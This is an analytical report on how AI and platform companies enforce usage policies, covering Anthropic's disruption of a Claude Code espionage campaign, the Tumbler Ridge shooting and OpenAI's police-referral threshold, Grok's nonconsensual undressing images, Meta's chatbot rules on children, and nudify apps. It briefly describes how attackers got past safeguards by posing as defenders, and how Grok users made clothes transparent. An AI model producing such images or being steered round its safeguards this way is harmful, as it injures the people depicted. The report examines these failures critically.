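*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented example. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation by a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers, and it published the case on 13 November.

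There is no sign that a journalist or regulator raised the matter first, so the detection, the bans and the repair all look unprompted. This is about the best public evidence available, but it doesn't show that detection was fast. The attackers told Claude they were doing defensive security work, and Anthropic concedes that this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. It doesn't say when the campaign began.

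Very few people could check the account. The victims and the authorities could each confirm their part of it, but Anthropic named neither. It also left out technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could have looked for in their own records. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers had to rely on Anthropic for both figures. Anthropic also used the case to argue that security teams should adopt AI for defence, which it sells.

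OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI banned the account, but the account must have stayed open for some time after the refused request, since the user was still submitting reports once the campaign was under way. OpenAI may not have noticed the first request, or it may have left the account open to watch it. Without dates, there is no way to know which.

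OpenAI's investigators found public posts and accounts that matched some of the tactics the user described. Outsiders can partly check such evidence because influence campaigns have to be visible to work. They can also partly check OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which concerns a supposed think tank with its own website and a published index of national "sovereignty". The website and index are open to examination, but only OpenAI can see the ChatGPT accounts behind them.

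There is good outside evidence for one scam in the February report. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to pose as law firms and the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier frauds. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public warnings about it. But the FBI alert that OpenAI cites dates from August 2025, six months before OpenAI published the case, and OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the accounts. It may have found them before the alert or gone looking because of it, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI with finding the scam unprompted.

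In another case, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, OpenAI estimated the damage mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and acknowledged that it could not verify their claims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web, one subscriber, whom Anthropic believed to be a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, had used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system ran on local models in Mali, so the ban had no effect on it. A company can enforce its policies without outside pressure and still act too late to help the people under surveillance.

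The September report also describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered worrying. Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries or biological agents, and did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The National (2026) quoted a complaint on X that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify. That complaint is fair for the biology cases, but Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the details, because publishing them could have helped someone build a weapon or ruined an innocent scientist's career.

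Threat reports are a poor guide to ordinary enforcement because the companies choose what goes into them. According to WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Gizmodo, or about two a month. Those cases are good evidence that OpenAI has investigators who can find sophisticated operations. They don't show how often such operations escape notice, or what happens when an ordinary user breaks the rules.

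### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of these four companies appears to publish ban, appeal or police-referral totals for its AI products the way Anthropic publishes bans. Google publishes how many reports it makes to NCMEC, but Briefly notes that Google doesn't specify what share relate to AI. A rise in Google's total could therefore come from its Gemini chatbot or any of its older services.

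Meta publishes detailed moderation figures for Facebook and Instagram, including what share of the content it acted on was found before any user reported it. But it earned no points in Stanford's 2025 index for disclosing how, or how often, it enforces the usage policies for its AI models.

Microsoft worked with OpenAI on OpenAI's first threat report, in February 2024, but that report covered only a few state-backed groups and gave no enforcement figures for Microsoft's own AI products. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, seems to publish no regular enforcement data.

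Google told the Stanford researchers in 2024 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which is still the closest any of the four companies has come to giving a total. Zero is surprising for a company with so many users. Google may have punished people under its other rules, or it may not have been enforcing the AI policy.

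## The OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge timeline, step by step

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Ministers, journalists, lawyers and a privacy regulator have since demanded explanations, so the public knows far more about this decision than about the roughly 200 police referrals that OpenAI counted in the third quarter of 2026.

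The five dates come out differently for the ban and for the referral:

| Date | The ban | The police referral |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published the rule | Before June 2025 | No threshold in the usage policy |
| OpenAI knew | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Outsiders exposed the case | By 23 February 2026 | By 23 February 2026 |
| OpenAI acted | June 2025 | After the attack on 10 February 2026 |
| OpenAI changed the rule or system | Promised on 26 February 2026 | "Several months" before 26 February 2026, by its own account |

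The exposure date is approximate. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and by 23 February the Canadian government had summoned OpenAI's safety officials, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026). OpenAI probably knew somewhat earlier that the story was coming.

### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's fullest description of events is a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should tell the police. OpenAI banned the user for breaking the policy but decided that the case didn't warrant a referral to the police.

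There is no sign that any outsider had flagged the account by then, so OpenAI detected and banned it unprompted. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, but its opponents rely on it too, because they argue that OpenAI noticed the danger and kept quiet.

How OpenAI decided not to alert the police is less certain. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and that management refused the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

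No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, OpenAI's leaders overruled the people whose job was to assess the risk, which is harder to defend than if the staff were divided and the leaders had to choose between conflicting opinions.

OpenAI has also worded its threshold in two ways. In the statement The Standard quoted, the company required a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". In O'Leary's letter, it required "credible and imminent planning". A credible plan to attack a school next winter would meet the first wording but not the second.

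This may just be careless drafting, but the attack came more than seven months after the ban, and violence that far away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's reviewers could have applied the stricter wording correctly and still not reported the future attacker. In that case, the threshold was wrong, and better training for reviewers would not have fixed it.

### After the attack

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting and described this as acting "proactively". The killings clearly prompted the referral, though it might count as unprompted if judged only by who raised the account first. It came too late to protect anyone, although it could still help investigators.

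OpenAI then found a second account that Van Rootselaar had used, and gave it to the police. The company already had a system meant to catch banned users who come back, O'Leary wrote, but it discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar was publicly named as the attacker. OpenAI had detected the first account unprompted. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second.

The day after the shooting, OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening a Canadian office. They had scheduled the meeting earlier, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. OpenAI may not yet have connected the attacker with the account it had banned. The times at which it made that connection and called the police would show how quickly it acted once it knew.

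On 24 February, Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa. They said afterwards that they were "disappointed" and expected to hear about concrete actions within days. O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February, with four commitments. OpenAI would work with the Canadian government to keep strengthening its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and point distressed users to help in their own communities. It would also improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

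Outside pressure prompted these commitments, as O'Leary more or less acknowledged. She wrote that the ministers had asked for the police contacts and that the meeting had "underscored that Canadians expect continued concrete action".

### The undated change to the criteria

OpenAI's main defence is that it had loosened its referral criteria before anyone complained. O'Leary wrote that it did so "several months ago", with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under these criteria if it discovered it today.

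O'Leary was writing 16 days after the attack, so if "several months" is accurate, OpenAI changed its criteria before the killings and this case can't have prompted the change. Global News asked exactly when the change happened and had no answer when it published. OpenAI had also left similar questions unanswered the day before, and it still gave no date when it described the flexible criteria again in its safety statement of 28 April. The evidence for the timing is therefore an imprecise remark by an executive who was trying to reassure angry ministers. It may well be true, but dated copies of the old and new criteria would be much better evidence.

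An early date would also make OpenAI's inaction harder to explain. If the criteria changed in October, for example, OpenAI had about four months to reopen the case before the attack. If a dozen employees had argued about this account, some of them would probably have remembered it when the company relaxed the criteria they had argued over. OpenAI evidently still had enough information to assess the account in February 2026, because O'Leary could tell the minister that it would now qualify.

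OpenAI did not mention reviewing old bans in either the February letter or the April statement. Rereading every banned account would have been slow and intrusive, but the company could have reviewed only the bans for violence in which staff had considered calling the police, presumably a much shorter list.

The claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is also weak because the people making it knew what Van Rootselaar had gone on to do. OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, and changing the criteria doesn't make the attack any more imminent in June 2025. A fairer test would mix her messages with similar ones from users who never hurt anybody, then have reviewers who don't know the case apply the new criteria. The revision would be an improvement if they referred her but few of the others. If they referred nearly everyone, the new criteria would catch this case but also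 lead to many false alarms.

### How often a company should call the police

False alarms are the main reason to want few referrals. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to weigh public safety against the privacy of its hundreds of millions of users. The company has also argued that alerting the authorities more broadly could cause unintended harm. It also has commercial reasons to say this, since referrals cost money and may frighten customers, but that doesn't mean the argument is only self-serving.

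Attackers are very rare, even among people who write alarming things. Suppose 10,000 users a year write something violent enough to reach a human reviewer, and ten of them later attack somebody. If reviewers recognised nine of the ten attackers and wrongly referred only 5% of the other users, they would send the police about 510 names, including about 500 people who would not attack anyone. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they have only the text to judge from.

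The other 500 would include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. A visit from armed police can go badly wrong, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis, and in some countries the police themselves are dangerous. A referral can also put someone in custody for weeks, as happened to the Brazilian farmer OpenAI reported.

Frequent police referrals could also reduce the number of warnings anyone sees. A person with violent thoughts might have accepted a helpline number from ChatGPT, but if they expect their messages to lead to a police report, they may keep quiet or switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors. To find more cases worth referring, OpenAI's staff would also have to read more private conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

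The police, however, can check things a reviewer can't, such as whether the user has access to guns or has threatened people before. A message that is weak evidence on its own may be alarming when added to what the police already know. That is a good reason for OpenAI to refer some cases that it can't judge to be credible by itself.

A company can also warn people other than the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, after it had banned Van Rootselaar. If a parent has linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may notify them when its reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These features are mainly for users in distress and work only if somebody has set them up, so they can't replace a referral to the police when someone else is in danger.

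Critics of OpenAI mostly object that it alone decides what to report. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters after the February letter that "these companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. He wanted a national minimum threshold. Giansante makes a similar case in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC. She points out that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report certain dangerous patients, but AI companies have no comparable duty. She argues that their incentives will therefore favour inaction.

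Someone can accept the whole privacy case and still agree with Eby and Giansante. If Parliament set a threshold as high as OpenAI's, the police would receive no more reports than they do now, but the public would know the threshold and could find out whether the company had followed it. OpenAI can reply that it revises its criteria faster than a legislature could, and it apparently did so here. But outsiders couldn't check the revision, because OpenAI didn't tell the Canadian government about it until after eight people had died.

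### What became of the promises

O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Eight months later, OpenAI published a count of its referrals, but it doesn't show how many concerned Canadians.

OpenAI's April safety statement gave more detail about the process but did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Reviewers refer a limited number of serious cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This matches the February promise about returning users, but the company did not say how many it catches.

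OpenAI was also under legal pressure when it released the statement. Cia Edmonds, a victim's mother, had already sued the company in British Columbia, as Patriquin (2026) reported on 10 March in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*. The day after the statement appeared, Sagan (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* that the families of seven victims had filed suits in California. OpenAI may have planned the statement for other reasons, but it is hard to call it unprompted.

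That spring, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. OpenAI had also made practical commitments, but Giansante wrote on 27 May that it had yet to provide its plan for setting up direct contacts with Canadian police.

By early September, mediation had failed. CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting had just announced 30 more lawsuits, and that Eby said this was because OpenAI had walked away from the talks. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written that week that it would "continue to engage in good faith". Eby supports the plaintiffs, so his account of why the mediation failed needs independent confirmation.

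### The lawsuits and the fight over records

British Columbia announced on 7 July that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). It filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's first account, that it did not tell the police before the attack, and that Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The province still has to prove that OpenAI was negligent and that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings. The second point is hard to prove because it depends on what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. OpenAI responded to the suit with condolences and a promise to keep working with governments, but did not address the individual allegations.

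OpenAI had already asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company argued the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI also argued that courts there could compel evidence more easily. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report.

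British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about the company's policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information.

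OpenAI then went to the province's Supreme Court, as the commissioner announced on 27 October (OIPC, *Newsroom*). Holliday (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* that the company wanted to end the investigation altogether. OpenAI is entitled to challenge an order it considers unlawful, but O'Leary had promised "an ongoing partnership with federal and provincial governments" in the same month that the commissioner first asked for the information, and eight months later the office was still trying to get it.

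The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could have influenced Van Rootselaar's behaviour. But the commissioner's request for policies and practices was broad, so the documents might also show when OpenAI changed its referral criteria.

OpenAI also refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history, and asked the California court to keep it sealed. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on stored communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of the request to seal. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, CP24 reported, and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives.

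The privacy argument for sealing these logs is much weaker than the one for limiting police referrals. A high threshold for calling the police protects many living users who have done nothing wrong, while sealing the logs would mainly have protected OpenAI from scrutiny. The logs should help outsiders judge whether Van Rootselaar's messages met the threshold in June 2025. They will need OpenAI's internal records to learn what its staff recommended and when the company rewrote its criteria.

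## Other timelines from AI and platform companies

The same five dates are available, at least roughly, for five other cases. These cases are included because journalists, researchers or plaintiffs brought them to public attention, so they show how companies respond once outsiders are involved, but not how often enforcement fails.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

xAI, which makes Grok, is one of Elon Musk's companies. Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk also owns, so anyone there can reply to a photo with an instruction, and Grok posts the result underneath for everyone to see. From late December 2025, users did this on a huge scale to undress people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Vergnolle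 (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

xAI had banned much of this a year earlier. The acceptable use policy that xAI (2025) brought into force on 2 January 2025 prohibited "the sexualization or exploitation of children" and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". It didn't mention undressing, and a user could argue that a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic. For children there was no such loophole.

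The company had also been warned on 6 May 2025, when Maiberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* that anyone could reply "remove her clothes" to a photo and get back a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. After that article, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So by May xAI knew about the problem and could make Grok refuse, at least when the request was that blunt.

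*Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives a day-by-day account of how the problem returned in December. Between 20 and 22 December, more and more users found they could get Grok to produce an image of a scantily clad person and then make the clothes transparent. On 24 December, Musk announced a feature that let people on X edit images with Grok without the original poster's permission. By the end of the month, these image requests had become a craze.

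The next table lists each restriction and what governments had done by that date. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) is the source for most of the government actions. Ofcom is the British regulator for online safety.

| Date in January 2026 | What X or xAI did | What governments and regulators had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 January | Took down some images of minors | French prosecutors had promised an investigation; India had demanded a report within 72 hours |
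| 9 January | Limited image editing on X to paying users | Malaysia had announced an investigation; Ofcom had given X until that day to explain itself; the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 14 January | Stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users, and promised further blocks in some countries | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok; Ofcom had opened a formal investigation; California's attorney general had just opened another |

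Musk's first public reaction, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, as usage policies generally do, and Ireland's communications minister did the same. But xAI's own model made the pictures and posted them from its own account, so the company could have stopped most of this without identifying any users.

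Some evidence suggests that the company was already acting. It took down the images of minors described in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), although it didn't answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the American law on removing intimate images, said he was encouraged by X's announcement that it was removing unlawful images and the users responsible. But removing images one at a time could not keep up with the volume. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January, or roughly 160,000 a day. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

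Limiting the feature to subscribers on 9 January didn't stop the abuse either. Paying users could continue, and others could still make such images for free on Grok's website.

Outside pressure came before both restrictions, but the dates don't show which pressure mattered. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline. The second came shortly after California opened its investigation, as Andrews noted for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. But some government acted almost every day that fortnight, so a restriction on any date would have come close to a government action.

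Part of the January change was closer to compelled enforcement. DW reported that the ban on editing photos covered all users, including paying subscribers. X's separate promise to stop users generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear applied only where such pictures are illegal. Hendrix and Jahangir list no court order requiring this safeguard, but X limited it to places where the law gave the company a reason to act.

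The restrictions also left gaps. On 15 January, reporters could still get nude images of real people from Grok's standalone app and website, including in Britain. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok again. It still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the subject did not consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Months later, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder said in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that Grok and X had made some changes but were still below the standard of other mainstream tools.

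The current policy, in force since 14 August 2026 and published under the company's new name, SpaceXSI (2026), forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", which settles the argument about bikinis. The new wording wouldn't have changed much for children, since the old rule already covered them and users broke it anyway.

The official investigations have been slow. The European Commission opened one on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that its outcome was still pending. X already had a legal duty to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

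Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was also still open in October. Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, a fault that had not made the headlines because it didn't directly involve Grok. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it, which is a clear example of enforcement prompted by a regulator.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

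Grok's users broke a published rule. At Meta, the internal rules themselves allowed the behaviour that caused the scandal.

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to a Reuters investigation reported by Global News (2025). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved the document, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

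After Reuters sent it questions in early August 2025, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romance with children. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters story, is dated 14 August, so this all took less than two weeks. Meta made the change before the public knew about the passages, but Reuters still prompted it, because Meta knew that Reuters had them.

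A day later, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) complained that the company had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages were mistakes and contradicted the company's actual policies, which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also conceded that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. It is hard to believe that all three departments that approved the document missed a bad example about children, even in 200 pages. If they did, their approval was a weak safeguard.

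Meta also had an earlier reason to check its standards. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but said it had taken extra measures, which is evidence that it was already working on the problem before Reuters called. But the passages stayed in the standards until August, so Meta either didn't reread the standards after the April story or reread them and left the passages in.

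Nobody could have discovered any of this by reading Meta's public policies. A moderator who followed the internal standards would have approved conversations that the public rules appeared to forbid, and recorded no violation. Deleting the passages didn't change how the chatbots behaved. Changing that was the more important fix, and at the end of August Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

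### Teenagers on Character.AI and ChatGPT

Character.AI lets people chat with invented personas, and for years it allowed teenage users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Character.AI announced new safety features within about a day. More changes followed that December, including better detection of violating content and revised terms of service, but *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that they didn't keep minors off the platform.

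On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. The company also introduced age checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect on 25 November and that teenagers can still use other features, such as making videos.

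Character.AI more or less admitted that outside pressure made it change its product, which companies rarely do. It cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The company may have omitted the lawsuits out of legal caution, since saying that a lawsuit prompted the change would help the plaintiff. The omission of safety research is more revealing, because the announcement was the obvious place to mention it if Character.AI had found the danger through its own research.

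In its explanation, Character.AI also cited the possibility that open-ended chat could affect teenagers badly "even when content controls work perfectly". If so, enforcing the old rules more strictly would not have been enough, and the company had to change the rule about who could use the product. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google, which had close financial ties to it, were settling families' lawsuits.

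OpenAI moved faster. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days later, on 29 September. It denied that ChatGPT was responsible for Raine's death. Fortune reports that the company had said its work with mental health professionals was continuing.

Some of that work probably did begin before the lawsuit. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards and plans, including parental controls, and wrote that recent tragedies had led it to share this sooner than intended. Five weeks is also a short time to design and release a system that links parents' accounts to their children's. The lawsuit most likely sped up something OpenAI already had in mind, though only internal plans dated before 26 August would prove that.

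OpenAI argued in its court defence that Raine had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. But OpenAI hadn't enforced those terms against him. His parents' complaint alleges that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, while his account stayed open. If nobody at OpenAI read those flags, the company arguably didn't know about the danger for the purpose of dating the case. However, it had a working detector and no process for getting a person to act on repeated flags.

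The right response to a suicidal teenager is not obvious, and closing his account could leave him more isolated. Still, a company makes a weak argument if, after a user's death, it cites a rule it never enforced against him while he was alive.

### OpenAI's ban on political campaigning

In March 2023, before it could enforce such a rule, OpenAI prohibited people from using its models to produce campaign material in high volumes or to target it at particular demographic groups. That August, at the Washington Post's request, ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and another to win over city dwellers in their twenties for Joe Biden.

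OpenAI told the Post that it was still developing technical safeguards and didn't want to block legitimate material, such as campaigns to prevent disease or marketing for small businesses. It is hard for a classifier to distinguish a leaflet about vaccination from one about a candidate. But five months after publishing the rule, OpenAI wasn't stopping even requests that named the candidate and the target group. It doesn't seem to have announced a specific fix in response to the article.

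In January 2024, a political group supporting Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, launched a chatbot that imitated Phillips. The start-up Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology. The Washington Post wrote about the group, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days, on 19 January. Delphi then took the bot down, shortly before the New Hampshire primary.

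OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. It had restated both rules earlier that week in a post about the year's elections. The bot was a publicity tool that anyone could find, but OpenAI imposed the ban only after the Post's article prompted it to.

OpenAI kept its ban on campaigning when it rewrote its policies in October 2025. It now enforces the ban as it enforces most of its rules, through refusals by the model, monitoring and account bans. Some of this enforcement works without outside help. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. The political cases OpenAI publishes are mostly covert influence operations, often linked to foreign governments. It publishes no count of ordinary campaigns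 that it has warned or banned, so outsiders have to test for themselves whether a candidate's staff could get away today with what the Post did in 2023.

### Nudify apps and their advertisements

A nudify app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Meta, Apple and Google prohibit such products, but all three have repeatedly made money from them. The rule-breakers are business customers, and the companies can check their products or advertisements before anyone sees them.

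In June 2025, CBS News found hundreds of ads for nudify apps on Meta's platforms. After CBS asked about them, Meta removed the ones it had identified, deleted the pages that ran them and blocked the web addresses they led to. Days later, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI, alleging that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad review after its ads were removed.

If so, Meta was removing CrushAI's ads before CBS called. That is better evidence of earlier action than most companies in these cases can offer, though it doesn't show who spotted the ads. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had reported in January that CrushAI ran more than 8,000 ads on Meta in the first two weeks of 2025, so Meta had several months' notice of CrushAI's advertising. Meta's lawsuit was a heavier sanction than deleting ads, but it came only after the second round of publicity.

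The app stores followed a similar pattern. Google Play's rules ban apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke, 9to5Mac reported. On 27 January 2026, while senators were pressing Apple and Google to enforce their rules against X and Grok, a watchdog called the Tech Transparency Project reported finding 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store (Campaign for Accountability, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, 2026). Simple searches for words like "nudify" brought them up.

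The watchdog and CNBC contacted Apple, and the following Monday Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026), also citing CNBC, gives 24 and adds that Google had suspended several. At least 19 of the 47 apps on Apple's list were still available. Apple may have decided that some of them had innocent uses, because a general image editor can also be used to undress people, but that reason wouldn't apply to apps that used the word "nudify" in their advertising.

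A second investigation in April tested whether the stores had fixed their systems or only removed the apps on the list. Campaign for Accountability's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (2026) reported that the stores were still approving some nudify apps and leading people to them through their own search suggestions and advertisements. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. After outsiders again contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

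Twice in three months, a watchdog with far fewer people than Apple or Google found dozens of violations involving nudify apps in their stores, partly by searching for obvious words, which the companies could have done themselves. The stores may well reject many other nudify apps that nobody hears about, and an app can look harmless when it is submitted and change later.

### The dates side by side

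Once outsiders named an account or an app, companies usually removed it within days. The time they took to change a product varied far more, from about a day for Character.AI's first safety features to a year for its ban on teenage chat. Response time is a poor measure of a company's goodwill because deleting a listed app is much easier than giving up a whole group of customers. Quick fixes can also fail. Grok was digitally undressing people again less than eight months after xAI first dealt with the problem, and after 11 weeks the app stores needed a second list of apps to remove.

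For most cases, the table gives only the date when somebody asked the company about the violation. The company may have known about it earlier.

| Case | Rule in force | Company knew | Outsiders exposed it | Company acted | Exposure to action | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | Before June 2025; no referral threshold in the usage policy | June 2025 | By 23 February 2026 | Ban in June 2025; police referral after 10 February 2026 | Ban came about eight months before exposure | Ban unprompted; referral prompted by the attack |
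| Grok, first episode | 2 January 2025 | By May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | Refusals soon afterwards | Probably days | Prompted |
| Grok, second episode | 2 January 2025 | By 2 January 2026 | By 2 January 2026 | Paying users only, 9 January; editing ban, 14 January | At least 7 and 12 days | Prompted; country blocks closer to compelled |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Internal rule allowed the conduct | When its teams approved the rule, date unknown | Early August 2025 | By 14 August 2025 | Under two weeks | Prompted |
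| Character.AI, under-18s | Teenagers allowed to chat | By October 2024 | October 2024 | First features in October 2024; chat ban announced 29 October 2025 | About a day; about a year | Prompted |
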